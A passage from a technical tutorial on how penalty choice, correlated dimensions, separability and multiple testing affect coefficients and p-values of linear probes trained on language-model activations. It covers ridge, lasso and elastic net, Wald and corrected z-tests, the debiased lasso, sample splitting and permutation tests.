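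Reported penalty values are hard to compare because conventions differ. Many elastic net programs take an overall strength and a mixing parameter α. In the software package *eNetXplorer*, α = 1 means pure lasso, but in *Genomic selection using regularized linear regression models* it means pure ridge. Some formulas, such as the one in *Development and evaluation of machine learning-based prediction-modelling for initial vancomycin serum concentrations*, average the squared errors instead of summing them, so their λ equals the λ used here divided by n. Logistic regression in scikit-learn uses a parameter C, and a larger C means a weaker penalty.

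### Correlated and redundant dimensions

The penalties differ most when dimensions are correlated. Suppose two standardised dimensions have a correlation of 0.99. Their sum varies a lot but their difference hardly varies, so the data barely constrain how the weight is divided between them. An unpenalised probe may give one a large positive weight and the other a large negative one from noise alone. The random error in each weight is about seven times what it would be without the correlation. Standardising each dimension doesn't help, because their difference still hardly varies.

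Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, give a formula that covers this case. They describe the activations by their principal components, which are uncorrelated directions in activation space. The ridge weight along each such direction is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

When λ is zero, a direction with a tiny variance has a tiny divisor, so a chance covariance produces a large weight. With 8,000 examples and a target with a standard deviation of 1, a pure-noise direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 typically gets a weight of about 1.1, while one with a standard deviation of 1 gets about 0.01. A penalty with λ/n = 1.25 reduces the weight of 1.1 to about 0.0001.

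The same formula shows what ridge does with redundancy. Suppose k dimensions are identical standardised copies of one signal, each with covariance c with the target. The principal component that averages them has variance k and covariance c√k, so its weight is c√k / (k + λ/n). Each copy receives a share of 1/√k of that weight, which gives

weight of each copy = c / (k + λ/n)

With λ/n = 0.1, a single copy gets a weight of c/1.1, or 0.91c, while ten copies get c/10.1 each, or 0.099c. The total weight on the signal rises slightly, to 0.99c, but no single dimension has a large coefficient. *Evaluation of the lasso and the elastic net* gives the rule of thumb that each of k copies gets 1/k of the weight a single copy would get, which is a close approximation when the penalty is weak.

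A concept that the network encodes redundantly can therefore produce only small coefficients. Suppose ten dimensions are copies of one another, each with a correlation of 0.8 with the target, and an eleventh dimension, unrelated to them, has a correlation of 0.15. With λ/n = 0.1, each copy gets a coefficient of 0.079 and the eleventh dimension gets 0.136. The eleventh dimension has the largest coefficient, although it explains about 2% of the target's variance and each copy alone explains 64%.

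With lasso, any way of dividing the total weight among identical copies of a dimension gives the same predictions and the same penalty, as long as all the weights have the same sign, so there is no unique solution. In real data the copies are never quite identical, and which one keeps its weight depends on small chance differences in the sample. *eNetXplorer* warns that lasso "can arbitrarily pick one" of a correlated set and ignore the rest. Zero weights on the other dimensions are therefore not evidence that they lack the signal.

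The elastic net combines the ridge and lasso penalties. With k identical copies and a positive c, each copy gets (c − λ₁/2n) / (k + λ₂/n), or zero if the numerator is negative. The copies therefore enter or leave the probe together, which they would not do under lasso. *Genomic selection using regularized linear regression models* adds that the elastic net can select more dimensions than there are examples, which lasso cannot. Lasso's limit matters for a probe on hundreds of thousands of neurons with a few thousand labelled texts.

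Emneby and colleagues also tested whether the penalty affects how well a probe finds directions that the network uses. They trained probes on 8,000 prompts to predict people's birth years from the 4,096 residual-stream dimensions in one layer of Llama-2-7B. They then copied the activation's component along the probe's direction from one person's prompt into another's, and checked whether the predicted decade moved towards the first person's. With the unpenalised probe, the error in the predicted decade was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The best ridge probe reduced it to 7.1, close to the 6.4 achieved by a direction trained to change the output.

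In Llama, a test on new data also showed that the unpenalised probe had overfit, with squared error rising from 0.05 on the training examples to 0.38 on new ones. But in a small transformer trained on an artificial task, the unpenalised probe predicted held-out data about ten times better than the ridge probe, yet intervening with it had no effect on the output. Too strong a penalty also made the interventions worse in both networks. These results cover only two networks and regressions on numerical targets, so they don't settle how best to penalise a logistic probe. They do show that the penalty that gives the best predictions can be a poor choice when the claim is about what the network uses.

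### Separability

Logistic probes have a further problem when examples are scarce. If some linear boundary puts every training example on the correct side, scaling up all the weights always improves the fit, so the best unpenalised coefficients are infinite. For instance, an example with log-odds of 2 in favour of its true label adds about 0.127 to the negative log-likelihood. Doubling all the weights raises the log-odds to 4 and lowers this to 0.018, and doubling them again lowers it to 0.0003.

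A linear boundary can perfectly separate examples even when their labels are random. In 1965 Thomas Cover calculated how often this happens for points with no special alignment, and the probability falls sharply at about two examples per dimension. With 768 dimensions and an intercept, a perfect boundary exists about 99.99% of the time for 1,400 examples, half the time for 1,538 and about 0.004% of the time for 1,700. If the labels do depend on the activations, perfect separation persists with more examples.

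Many probes are well below this threshold. *Temporal Preference Concepts* trains probes with 2,560 dimensions on a dataset of 600 prompts, so barring special alignments, some boundary separates those prompts perfectly however they are labelled. A probe on all 348,160 feedforward neurons of Gemma 3 4B would need about 700,000 examples to reach two per dimension. Gao, Zhu and colleagues report that language model activations are often nearly separable.

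A penalty keeps the weights finite, because beyond some point larger weights add more to the penalty than they improve the fit. But the penalty then sets the overall size of the coefficients. Halving it makes them grow, even though the network and the labels are the same. An odds ratio computed from such a coefficient therefore reflects the penalty at least as much as the concept. If the penalty is zero or very weak, the size depends on when the fitting program stopped. In one of Gao, Zhu and colleagues' tests, on the first layer they examined in Gemma-7B, 16 of 20 weakly penalised fits reached the step limit before converging.

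The penalty also affects the relative sizes of the coefficients. Gao, Zhu and colleagues repeatedly dropped a random 20% of the training data, refitted the probe and compared the resulting directions by cosine similarity. The typical similarity was 0.90 when they tuned the ridge penalty on separate data and 0.81 when they used a fixed one. Differences between class means, which require no penalty, were the most stable, with a typical similarity of 0.99.

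### Rotation and the choice of basis

Rotating the activation space gives the same activations new axes, each a linear combination of the old ones. Whether a probe trained on the rotated activations makes the same predictions depends on the penalty.

Rotating the activations doesn't change a ridge probe's predictions. If we rotate the weight vector with them, every w·x stays the same. The ridge penalty also stays the same, because it is the squared length of the weight vector and rotation preserves length. The best ridge probe in the new axes is therefore the old one, rotated. Its accuracy is identical, but a signal that lay entirely on dimension 412 can be spread over all 768 new dimensions, and a signal that was spread out can end up on one.

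Rotating the axes changes lasso's predictions. The weight vector (1, 0) has a lasso penalty of 1. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which has the same length but a penalty of 1.41. Lasso therefore works best when the signal lies along a few axes.

A ridge probe that performs well therefore provides no evidence that individual coordinates encode the concept, but a sparse lasso probe can provide some. The researcher can standardise the activations once, rotate them at random many times, and refit the lasso after each rotation without standardising again. If the lasso needs far fewer dimensions on the original axes than on the rotated ones to reach the same accuracy, the original axes are special for this concept. Otherwise, the lasso selected those dimensions only because it was fitted on those axes.

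There is more reason to treat feedforward neurons as special than residual-stream axes, because each neuron has its own nonlinearity, but the axes are not entirely arbitrary either. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) examines the matrices through which attention layers write to the residual stream. In LLaMA-2-7B, dimension 1512 stands out in all 32 layers. If the axes were randomly rotated, a few coordinates would not stand out so consistently. A handful of outlier dimensions are therefore special, but this doesn't imply that the network stores tense or truth in any one of the thousands of others.

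### Linguistic Correlation Analysis

In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) made it standard to identify neurons from the weights of a penalised probe. Their method, Linguistic Correlation Analysis, trains an elastic net logistic probe to predict properties such as a word's part of speech. They applied it to translation and language models built from LSTMs, the recurrent networks common before transformers. They hoped the lasso penalty would find neurons that specialise in a property, while the ridge penalty would keep groups of correlated neurons together.

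The probe has a separate set of weights for each label (noun, verb and so on), so the researchers needed a way to combine them into one ranking. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. For each label, sort the neurons by the absolute size of their weights.
2. Take the top neurons that together make up a small percentage of that label's total absolute weight.
3. Combine the neurons from all labels and put them at the head of the ranking.
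4. Raise the percentage, add any new neurons to the end of the ranking, and continue until it reaches 100%.

Suppose the weights for "noun" are 5, 3, 1 and 1. A threshold of 50% of the weight mass selects only the first neuron, and a threshold of 80% selects the first two. Dalvi and colleagues also used the number of neurons needed to reach 25% to measure how widely the network spreads a property. Nouns needed several dozen neurons, while months of the year needed only a couple.

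Scale and redundancy affect such counts. LSTM outputs lie between −1 and 1, which limits differences in scale. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) later applied the method to BERT and XLNet, where rogue dimensions make ranking by raw weight much riskier. Dalvi and colleagues' results show the effect of redundancy. Their probe for English parts of speech in a translation model was 93.5% accurate. Accuracy fell to 15.8% when they kept only the 10% of neurons with the smallest weights and didn't retrain the probe. After they retrained it on those neurons, accuracy reached 80.6%. The low-weight neurons therefore carried a lot of information that the original probe had taken from other neurons.

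To choose the penalties, Dalvi and colleagues tried nine values of each on the same task. Accuracy was 94.01% with no penalty and 93.40% at their final choice of 0.00001 for both. It stayed between 93.37% and 94.01% for all 20 combinations in which λ₁ was at most 0.00001 and λ₂ at most 0.0001. It collapsed only at much larger penalties, falling to 82.8% with a λ₁ of 0.001 and no ridge penalty. Each of these 20 probes has its own ranking of neurons, but their accuracies are too similar to determine which one to interpret. The researchers had 20,000 training sentences for about 2,000 neurons, and accuracy is likely to depend more on the penalty when data are scarcer. Gao, Zhu and colleagues found that tuning the penalty improved average accuracy by 3.5 percentage points over a fixed one.

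Durrani and colleagues found it "cumbersome and error-prone" to choose the penalties by hand and replaced this with an automatic score:

score = 0.5 × (A_top − A_bottom) − 0.5 × (A_unpenalised − A_penalised)

A_top and A_bottom are the probe's accuracies with only the top or bottom 20% of neurons left on, and the second bracket is the accuracy lost to the penalty. A penalty that lowers accuracy by one point still scores higher if it widens the gap between A_top and A_bottom by more than one point. The procedure is explicit and repeatable, but it is designed to favor probes that concentrate their weight. A wide gap is therefore partly a result of the selection, and is weak evidence that the network itself concentrates the property in the top neurons.

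The probe did not always score much higher with the top neurons than with random ones. On a complex syntactic task in BERT, it scored 75.1% with the top 20% of neurons and 71.1% with a random 20%. Other ways of ranking neurons may do better, which prediction and ablation tests could check.

### Reporting coefficients across a range of penalties

The example with ten copies and a lone dimension shows how a ranking can reverse while predictions stay nearly as good. The copies each have a correlation of 0.8 with the target, and the lone dimension has one of 0.15:

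| λ/n | Weight of the lone dimension | Weight of each copy | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.136 | 0.079 | 66.2% |
| 1 | 0.075 | 0.073 | 65.2% |
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.067 | 63.5% |
| 10 | 0.014 | 0.040 | 48.4% |

The order switches when λ/n is about 1.1, though the quality of the predictions does not change notably there. A researcher would name the lone dimension if they reported only the first row, but the copies if they reported only the third.

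Such reversals follow a pattern. Emneby and colleagues note that when the ridge penalty becomes very large, the weights become proportional to each dimension's covariance with the target. For standardised dimensions, this gives the same order as their marginal correlations. Increasing the penalty from weak to strong therefore gradually shifts the ranking from estimated conditional association to marginal association.

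This also makes the sweep a useful check for suppressors. In the worked suppressor example, an unpenalised least-squares probe on standardised channels gives the second channel 43% of the first channel's weight. This ratio falls to 21% at λ/n = 1 and about 4% at λ/n = 9. The weight on a dimension that carries the signal itself doesn't shrink this way relative to the others.

A single list of top coefficients hides all of this. The following procedure takes little more work, since fitting a linear probe is cheap:

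1. Standardise the dimensions using the training data, and report how many have extreme values and how you treated them.
2. Write out the objective in full, including whether it adds up or averages the errors, so that others can work out λ/n.
3. Fit the probe for a wide range of penalties, such as λ/n from 0.0001 to 100 with several values per factor of ten. For an elastic net, repeat this for a few mixtures of the two penalties.
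4. Measure performance on held-out data for each penalty, and mark the range in which it is nearly as good as the best. Decide in advance what "nearly" means, for example within one standard error.
5. For every dimension you intend to name, plot its standardised coefficient and its rank across that whole range. Report how many of the top ten or twenty dimensions stay in the list throughout.
6. List the other dimensions that correlate strongly with each named one, and give the total weight of the group as well as the individual weights.

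If a dimension keeps its sign and a high rank across the range of penalties, its rank doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of penalty. If it ranks high only under weak penalties, it may be a suppressor or a lone weak signal. If it ranks high only under strong penalties, it probably shares its information with many other dimensions, and the claim should be about the group. The claim should also be about the group when a lasso picks different members of a correlated group at different penalties.

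A stable rank can still come from a quirk of one sample, so stability selection repeats the fit on many random subsets of the data. The sweep also doesn't provide p-values. Penalties shrink coefficients towards zero, so the usual standard error formulas need correction.

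## Standard errors and p-values for a single coefficient

Statistical software prints a p-value beside every coefficient of an ordinary logistic regression. The p-value comes from the Wald test, which compares the coefficient with an estimate of its random error. The test works well when examples vastly outnumber dimensions and the researcher chose the dimension before seeing the data. Few probes meet both conditions, and most are also trained with a penalty, so they usually need a corrected test or a different one.

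### The Wald test

The null hypothesis is that dimension j has a true coefficient of zero in a model that includes all the other dimensions.

1. Fit the probe without a penalty to get the estimate b.
2. Compute the information matrix, XᵀWX. X has one row per example and one column per dimension, plus a column of ones for the constant. W is a diagonal matrix with the value p(1 − p) for each example, where p is the predicted probability.
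3. Invert this matrix. The square root of its diagonal entry for dimension j is the standard error (SE), which estimates how much b would vary from one sample to another.
4. Calculate z = b / SE.
5. Find the probability that a standard normal variable is at least as far from zero as z. This is the p-value, and it is 0.05 when z is 1.96 or −1.96.

*A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression* (Sur and Candès, 2018) reproduces typical output from the statistics program R. One coefficient is 9.48 with a standard error of 4.65, so z is 2.04 and the p-value is 0.042. Another is slightly larger, at 9.81, but its standard error is 5.66 and its p-value is 0.083. Ranking a probe's dimensions by coefficient can therefore give a different order than ranking them by significance.

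### Correlated dimensions

The standard error depends on four things:

SE ≈ 1 / √( n · v · s² · (1 − R²) )

Here n is the number of examples, v is the average of p(1 − p), s is the dimension's standard deviation, and R² is the share of its variance that the other dimensions explain. The factor 1 / (1 − R²) is the variance inflation factor. If the other dimensions explain 50% of the variance, the standard error is 1.4 times what it would be without correlation. It is 3.2 times that value at 90% and ten times at 99%.

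If a probe's predictions are near 50%, v is about 0.25. With 10,000 examples, the coefficient on a standardised dimension that is uncorrelated with the others then has a standard error of 0.02, so a coefficient of 0.05 has a z of 2.5 and a p-value of 0.012. If the other dimensions explain 99% of this dimension's variance, the standard error rises to 0.2, and the same coefficient has a z of 0.25 and a p-value of 0.80. Bringing the standard error back down to 0.02 would take a million examples.

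The large standard error is correct, because the data can't determine which of several near-copies should get the weight. The researcher can still test whether the group as a whole matters. The Wald statistic for k coefficients together is bᵀV⁻¹b, where b now lists the group's coefficients and V is the matching block of the inverse information matrix. If all k true coefficients are zero, this statistic follows a chi-square distribution with k degrees of freedom. McInerney and Burke (2026), in *Investigating Statistical Inference and Covariate Effects in Shallow Neural Networks*, use a version of this test on all the weights that connect one input to a small network.

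BERT is an extreme case because each layer ends with a normalisation step that subtracts the mean of the 768 entries, rescales them, multiplies each by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. If we undo the offsets and gains, the entries of every activation vector sum to zero. Each dimension is therefore an exact linear function of the other 767, so regressing it on them gives an R² of 1 and, apart from rounding, every standard error is infinite. To estimate unpenalised coefficients, a researcher has to leave out at least one dimension, and the other coefficients will depend on which one is left out.

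### When the printed errors are too small

When the classes are separable, the unpenalised coefficients are infinite, but software may still print a table with p-values close to 1. As the coefficients grow, the predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1, so p(1 − p) approaches 0. At log-odds of 10, p(1 − p) is about 0.000045, which makes the standard error 74 times as large as at even odds. A probe that classifies its training data perfectly can therefore appear to have no significant dimensions.

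With somewhat more data the estimates are finite, and the errors go the other way. Sur and Candès simulated 4,000 examples with 800 independent, normally distributed dimensions. That is five examples per dimension, which some textbooks consider enough. They scaled the true coefficients so that the log-odds had a variance of 5, which puts about 95% of the true probabilities between 0.011 and 0.989. Even a perfect probe would be right only about 80% of the time on this data.

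The estimated coefficients were about 1.5 times the true ones. The probe would typically estimate a true log-odds of 1 (a probability of 73%) as 1.5 (82%). The estimates are too large because the probe fits some of the noise in the labels by making its predictions too extreme.

In a second simulation, half the true coefficients were zero. Over 10,000 repetitions, the estimates for these null dimensions had a standard deviation of about 4.75, whereas classical theory predicts 2.66. R computes its standard errors from the estimated coefficients, which makes them somewhat larger than 2.66, but they never reached 4.5 for the null dimension that Sur and Candès examined.

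They also computed p-values with the likelihood-ratio test, which compares the fit with and without a dimension. For null dimensions, 10.77% of the p-values were below 0.05, instead of the expected 5%. The relative excess was larger at smaller cut-offs, with 0.136% below 0.0001, about 14 times the expected share. At that cut-off, a probe with 768 null dimensions would have about one false positive on average, instead of 0.08.

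Ten examples per dimension, another common rule of thumb, is not enough either. With the same signal strength, the coefficients are 17% too large and their standard deviation is 26% above the classical prediction. With 50 examples per dimension, the coefficients are about 3% too large, according to a first-order approximation. Both problems get worse as the signal gets stronger, so a probe with 95% accuracy needs more data than these figures suggest.

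### Correcting the z-score

Sur and Candès worked out how the estimates behave when the number of dimensions p and the number of examples n grow together at a fixed ratio. Their results covered independent dimensions. Zhao, Sur and Candès (2020), in *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models*, extended them to correlated ones. The corrected score is

z = √n · τ · b / σ

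where τ is the standard deviation of the dimension once the others are known, or s√(1 − R²). To estimate τ², regress the dimension on all the others and divide the sum of squared residuals by n − p. The constant σ replaces the classical estimate of the noise. It comes from a system of three equations with only two inputs, the ratio p/n and the signal strength γ, which is the standard deviation of the true log-odds. The same equations give the factor by which the coefficients are inflated, and dividing by it removes the bias.

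Zhao and colleagues compared the classical Wald test with a corrected test on 4,000 examples with 800 correlated dimensions. The classical test gave p-values below 0.05 for 10.73% of null coefficients, and the corrected test for 5.20%.

The signal strength, γ, is unknown because it depends on the true coefficients. Sur and Candès estimate it by drawing smaller and smaller subsamples until half of them are perfectly separable, since the ratio of dimensions to examples at which this happens depends on γ. This is slow because each subsample has to be checked separately. *SLOE* (Yadlowsky, Yun and colleagues, 2021) rewrites the equations in terms of the variance of the fitted log-odds on new examples. It estimates that variance by approximating what the probe would predict for each example if that example had been left out of the training data. This takes about as long as fitting the probe once,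 and the paper comes with a Python package.

The proofs assume normally distributed dimensions. In simulations with genetic variables that take only the values 0, 1 and 2, the corrected p-values were still accurate, and Sur and Candès expect the theory to hold whenever extreme values are rare enough. It may not hold for activations with massive outliers.

A researcher who needs a p-value but not an odds ratio can often avoid these equations by regressing the 0/1 label on all the dimensions with ordinary least squares and using the standard t-test for dimension j. The t-statistic is the same as the label's t-statistic when dimension j is regressed on the label and the other dimensions. If the null hypothesis is true, the label has no effect in that second regression, so the test is exact if dimension j is a linear function of the others plus normal noise with constant variance, whether or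 not the logistic equation is correct. The test works even when the classes are separable, but it needs at least two more examples than dimensions, and considerably more to have much power.

### Penalised coefficients

Dividing a ridge probe's coefficient by its usual standard error doesn't give a valid z-score, mainly because the penalty can make a dimension's estimated coefficient nonzero on average even when its true coefficient is zero.

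Suppose two standardised dimensions have a correlation of 0.9, and a numerical target equals the first dimension plus noise with a variance of 1. The true coefficients are 1 and 0. A ridge penalty of λ/n = 0.1 gives expected coefficients of 0.725 and 0.225, because ridge shares weight between correlated dimensions. With 10,000 examples, the ordinary standard error of the second coefficient is 0.023, so its z is about 10 even though the second dimension has no effect.

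A better variance formula doesn't help. McInerney and Burke use a "sandwich" formula, (I + 2λ)⁻¹ I (I + 2λ)⁻¹, in which I is the information matrix and the λ terms apply only to its diagonal. It correctly accounts for how a penalty reduces random variation, but in the example it lowers the standard error to 0.012 and raises z to 18. McInerney and Burke intend the formula for very small penalties that only stabilise the fit, where the bias is negligible. Probing researchers usually choose the penalty to improve predictions, and it can be much larger.

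Sterzinger and Kosmidis (2023), in *Diaconis-Ylvisaker prior penalized likelihood for p/n → κ ∈ (0,1) logistic regression*, give valid p-values for a penalised logistic regression other than ridge. Their method replaces the labels 1 and 0 with less extreme values, then fits an ordinary logistic regression. The default values are 0.83 and 0.17 when there are two examples per dimension. The estimates are always finite, even for separable classes. The z-score has the same form as the one in Zhao and colleagues, with σ from a modified set of equations. Sterzinger and Kosmidis know of no equivalent for ridge, and in their preliminary simulations the formula did not work with ridge's own constants.

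One example of the method uses 1,000 images of handwritten digits with 140 features, where the task is to recognise a 7. It tests whether 64 of the features add anything to the other 76. Although there are about seven examples per feature, the models with and without the 64 features both separate the classes perfectly. The ordinary likelihood-ratio statistic is therefore 0, which suggests that the 64 features are useless. Without a correction, the penalised statistic is 64.4, almost exactly the value expected by chance with 64 degrees of freedom. After the correction it is 173.2, which is strong evidence that the features matter.

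The original proofs left out the constant term, which nearly every probe has. Sterzinger (2026), in *Proportional-limit asymptotics for Diaconis–Ylvisaker-penalised logistic regression with fitted intercept*, proves how the estimates behave when the constant is included, again assuming normally distributed dimensions. The paper also gives a way to estimate the unknown quantities in the equations. These results still require more examples than dimensions.

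### The debiased lasso

With more dimensions than examples, the best-known approach is to fit a lasso and then undo its bias. Cun-Hui Zhang and Stephanie Zhang, Sara van de Geer and colleagues, and Adel Javanmard and Andrea Montanari all published versions of this in 2014. For linear regression, the debiased estimate is

b + (1/n) M Xᵀ(y − Xb)

The vector b holds the lasso coefficients, and y − Xb holds the residuals, the part of the target that the lasso did not predict. Since all variables are centred, multiplying the residuals by Xᵀ/n gives their covariance with each dimension. If the lasso has shrunk a coefficient too far, this covariance is not zero. The matrix M approximates the inverse of the dimensions' covariance matrix and divides the leftover signal among correlated dimensions.

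In the earlier example of a standardised, uncorrelated dimension, the lasso shrank a weight of 0.80 to 0.75. The residuals have a covariance of 0.05 with the dimension and M is 1, so the formula adds 0.05 back and restores the estimate to 0.80. It also restores a coefficient that the lasso cut from 0.04 to 0, so the debiased estimates are no longer sparse. When there are more examples than dimensions and M is the exact inverse, the formula returns the ordinary least-squares estimates.

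With more dimensions than examples, the covariance matrix has no inverse, so M is only approximate. Let β be the true coefficients, ε the noise and S = XᵀX/n. The error of the debiased estimate is then

(1/n) M Xᵀε + (MS − I)(β − b)

The first term is random noise. Its standard deviation for dimension j is the noise level times √( (MSMᵀ)ⱼⱼ / n ), and dividing the debiased coefficient by this gives a z-score. The second term is leftover bias, which the z-score does not correct for. This bias is small if M is nearly an inverse of S and the lasso estimate is close to the true coefficients, which requires that few of them differ from zero.

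If s is the number of nonzero coefficients, the bias is at most of order s · log(p) / n, while the noise is of order 1/√n. So s has to be much smaller than √n / log(p). *Inference in high-dimensional logistic regression under tensor network dependence* (2026) gives essentially the same condition for linear and logistic regression, and extends this kind of inference to observations that depend on one another through a network. With 10,000 examples, √n / log(p) is about 15 for 768 dimensions and about 8 for the 348,160 feedforward neurons of Gemma 3 4B.

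Dense activations probably don't meet this condition. A concept's direction in the residual stream may not align with the axes, and a direction chosen at random has 768 nonzero entries. If 100 dimensions carry the same signal with independent noise, the best probe averages them, so all 100 have nonzero coefficients. Dalvi and colleagues retrained a probe on low-weight neurons and found it fairly accurate, which suggests that the information is widely spread. Every suppressor also adds to s. The condition is more plausible for sparse autoencoder latents, but a lasso probe with few nonzero coefficients doesn't establish it, because a lasso produces sparse coefficients whether or not the true ones are sparse.

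The logistic version replaces Xb in the residuals with the predicted probabilities, and M approximates the inverse of XᵀWX/n. This version needs a similar degree of sparsity. Even when the true coefficients are sparse, methods that rely on a lasso can perform poorly in moderate samples. Sterzinger and Kosmidis tested a related method, which uses a lasso to correct a least-squares fit, on simulated data with 400 to 2,000 examples and only five nonzero coefficients. Its p-values were too large and improved slowly with more data.

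### Testing a dimension chosen from the same data

The tests so far assume that the researcher chose the dimension before looking at the data. In practice, people fit a probe, find the largest coefficient and then test it, which neuroscientists call double dipping. If none of 768 independent dimensions has any relation to the label, the largest z-score will typically be about 3.3, with a p-value of 0.0009. The selected coefficient is also too large on average, because the estimate still includes the noise that helped make it the largest.

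If the researcher took the largest of 768 z-scores, correcting for 768 tests solves the problem. But if they chose the coefficient using a lasso, a search over layers and a few penalty values that were tried and discarded, it is hard to say how many tests to correct for. Two general remedies exist.

**Sample splitting** uses one half of the data for all exploration, including the choice of layer and penalty, and the other half to test the selected dimensions. Each document should stay within one half so that the halves are independent. The test needs no special formulas because the second half played no part in the selection.

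Splitting the data reduces power. A test that would have had 80% power on the full data has about 51% on half of it, and the selection also gets worse with less data. But the second probe can be much smaller. With 20 selected dimensions and 2,000 test examples, there are 100 examples per dimension, and the classical Wald test is usually adequate. The null hypothesis also changes, because the test now checks whether a dimension helps given the other 19 selected dimensions instead of the other 767. If a lasso kept one of two near-copies, the one it kept will look necessary, even though the full probe could have done without it.

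**Selective inference** uses all the data both to choose a dimension and to test it, then adjusts the p-value for the selection. Suppose the researcher tests a dimension only if its z-score is beyond 2 in either direction, and one dimension has a z-score of 2.5. Its ordinary p-value is 0.0124. Null z-scores go beyond 2 only 4.55% of the time, so among the null dimensions that get tested, 0.0124 / 0.0455, or 27%, are at least this extreme. The adjusted p-value is therefore 0.27. An adjusted p-value of 0.05 requires a z-score of about 3.05 in either direction.

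In 2016, Jason Lee and colleagues showed that the lasso selects a particular set of dimensions, with particular signs, exactly when the target values satisfy certain linear inequalities. When those inequalities hold, each coefficient in a refitted regression follows a normal distribution truncated at calculable limits, and this distribution gives the p-value. As with splitting, the null hypothesis concerns only the selected dimensions.

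In the simple example, selective inference is more powerful than splitting. If the true effect is three standard errors, the adjusted test detects it 48% of the time. Selecting on one half of the data with the same cut-off of 2 and testing on the other half detects it only 31% of the time. With a real lasso this advantage can disappear, because when an estimate lies close to one of its limits, the data contain little information about the coefficient and the confidence interval can be extremely wide. The method also assumes normal noise with known variance and a penalty fixed in advance, whereas most researchers tune the penalty on the same data. Logistic versions are only approximate. Splitting is the better choice for most probing work, because extra labelled text is usually easy to get and the guarantee holds for any method of selection, including one the researcher can't describe precisely.

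### Choosing a method

The main consideration is the number of independent examples per dimension. Many words from one document may count as little more than one example. The boundaries below are rough and assume a signal about as strong as in Sur and Candès's simulations. Stronger signals need more examples.

| Examples per dimension | Suitable test for a dimension chosen in advance |
|---|---|
| More than 50 | Unpenalised logistic regression with the classical Wald test |
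| 5 to 50 | The corrected z-score of Zhao and colleagues, with the signal strength estimated as in Yadlowsky and colleagues, or the least-squares t-test |
| 1 to 5, or separable classes | The penalised fit of Sterzinger and Kosmidis, or the least-squares t-test if examples clearly outnumber dimensions |
| Fewer than 1 | The debiased lasso if very few true coefficients are likely to be nonzero; otherwise, select a small set on half the data and test it on the other half |

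Real activations are not normally distributed, so the chosen test is worth checking on them. Sterzinger and Kosmidis did this for the digits. They kept the real features, set the coefficients under test to zero and generated 500 sets of artificial labels for each of 20 combinations of constant and signal strength. The distribution of their corrected statistic closely matched the theoretical one. A probing researcher can do the same with stored activation vectors. If the test is valid, about 5% of the p-values for a dimension whose coefficient was set to zero will be below 0.05. With 500 sets of labels, anything from 3% to 7% is consistent with a valid test.

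## Shuffling labels and resampling the data

The usual formulas for the standard error of a coefficient assume, among other things, that the probe's equation is correct and that examples far outnumber dimensions. In a permutation test, the researcher instead repeatedly shuffles the labels and refits the probe, then checks whether the real coefficient stands out from the shuffled ones. Refitting on random samples of the real data estimates how much the coefficient would vary from one dataset to another.

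### The permutation test

1. Choose a statistic, such as the absolute standardised coefficient of dimension 412, and fix the whole fitting procedure, including how to tune the penalty.
2. Fit the probe to the real labels and record the statistic.
3. Shuffle the labels among the examples, leave the activations alone, rerun the whole procedure and record the statistic again.
4. Do this B times, and let b be the number of shuffles whose statistic is at least as large as the real one.
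5. Compute p = (1 + b) / (B + 1).

The penalty should be retuned for each shuffle of the labels. Tuning it once on the real labels and reusing it for the shuffled ones gives the real fit an advantage over the shuffled fits, so the test is no longer exact.

The added 1 stands for the real labels. If the labels are unrelated to the activations, the real arrangement is effectively another random one. With 99 shuffles there are 100 arrangements, and the real one is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it comes first 1% of the time and in the top five 5% of the time. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions under which the formula is exact, including that the shuffles are all distinct. Repeats make the p-value slightly too large, which is harmless.

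Many programs compute b / B instead. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that this usually produces too many false positives. With 20 shuffles and a cut-off of 0.05, the false positive rate is 2/21, or 9.5%. The problem is worse with many tests, because b / B can be exactly zero, and a p-value of zero stays significant after any correction for multiple testing. In the paper's example, a researcher tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, and about 30 genes get a p-value of zero even if none has any effect. Under the same conditions, about 348 of the 348,160 feedforward neurons in Gemma 3 4B would get a p-value of zero.

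With B shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1 / (B + 1). *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that 20 shuffles are enough to get below 0.05. But a p-value from so few shuffles is imprecise. With 999 shuffles, a p-value near 0.05 has a random error of about 0.007, which is small enough for testing one dimension. Reaching a cut-off of 0.05 divided by 768 tests would take at least 15,359 shuffles, though the maximum-statistic correction needs far fewer.

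### What shuffling all the labels tests

Shuffling breaks the link between the labels and every dimension at once. The null hypothesis is therefore that the label is independent of the entire activation vector. The test is exact for this null, whatever the distribution of the activations and however many dimensions there are. It suits a claim about the whole probe, such as "this layer carries some information about tense". (An untrained network can pass it too, so it can't show that training put the information there.)

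It isn't generally valid for the null hypothesis that one coefficient is zero while others are not. Take again two standardised dimensions with a correlation of 0.9, and a numerical target equal to the first dimension plus noise with a variance of 1. The true coefficient of the second dimension is zero. With 10,000 examples, its estimated coefficient behaves as follows:

| Probe | Real targets: mean and standard deviation | Shuffled targets: mean and standard deviation | False positives at the 5% cut-off |
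|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge, λ/n = 0.1 | 0.225, 0.012 | 0, 0.017 | Nearly 100% |
| No penalty | 0, 0.023 | 0, 0.032 | 0.6% |

The ridge probe gives the second dimension part of the first dimension's weight. Shuffling the labels removes that weight, so the shuffled coefficients cluster around zero and the second dimension's original coefficient of 0.225 looks unusually large. The researcher would almost always report a false positive.

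Without a penalty, the error is in the opposite direction, and the test loses power. In the real data, the first dimension explains half the target's variance, so only the other half is noise. Shuffling the targets turns all of the variance into noise, so the coefficients spread out more than they should. Dividing each coefficient by its standard error largely fixes this, because the standard error also grows on the shuffled data. It doesn't help the ridge probe, whose problem is the nonzero mean.

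Shuffling does work for a single dimension if the statistic ignores the others, as the correlation between dimension 412 and the label does. It then tests the marginal null, which is that the dimension, considered alone, is unrelated to the label. In the example, the test would correctly reject this null for the second dimension, which has a real correlation with the target.

### Resampling one dimension given the others

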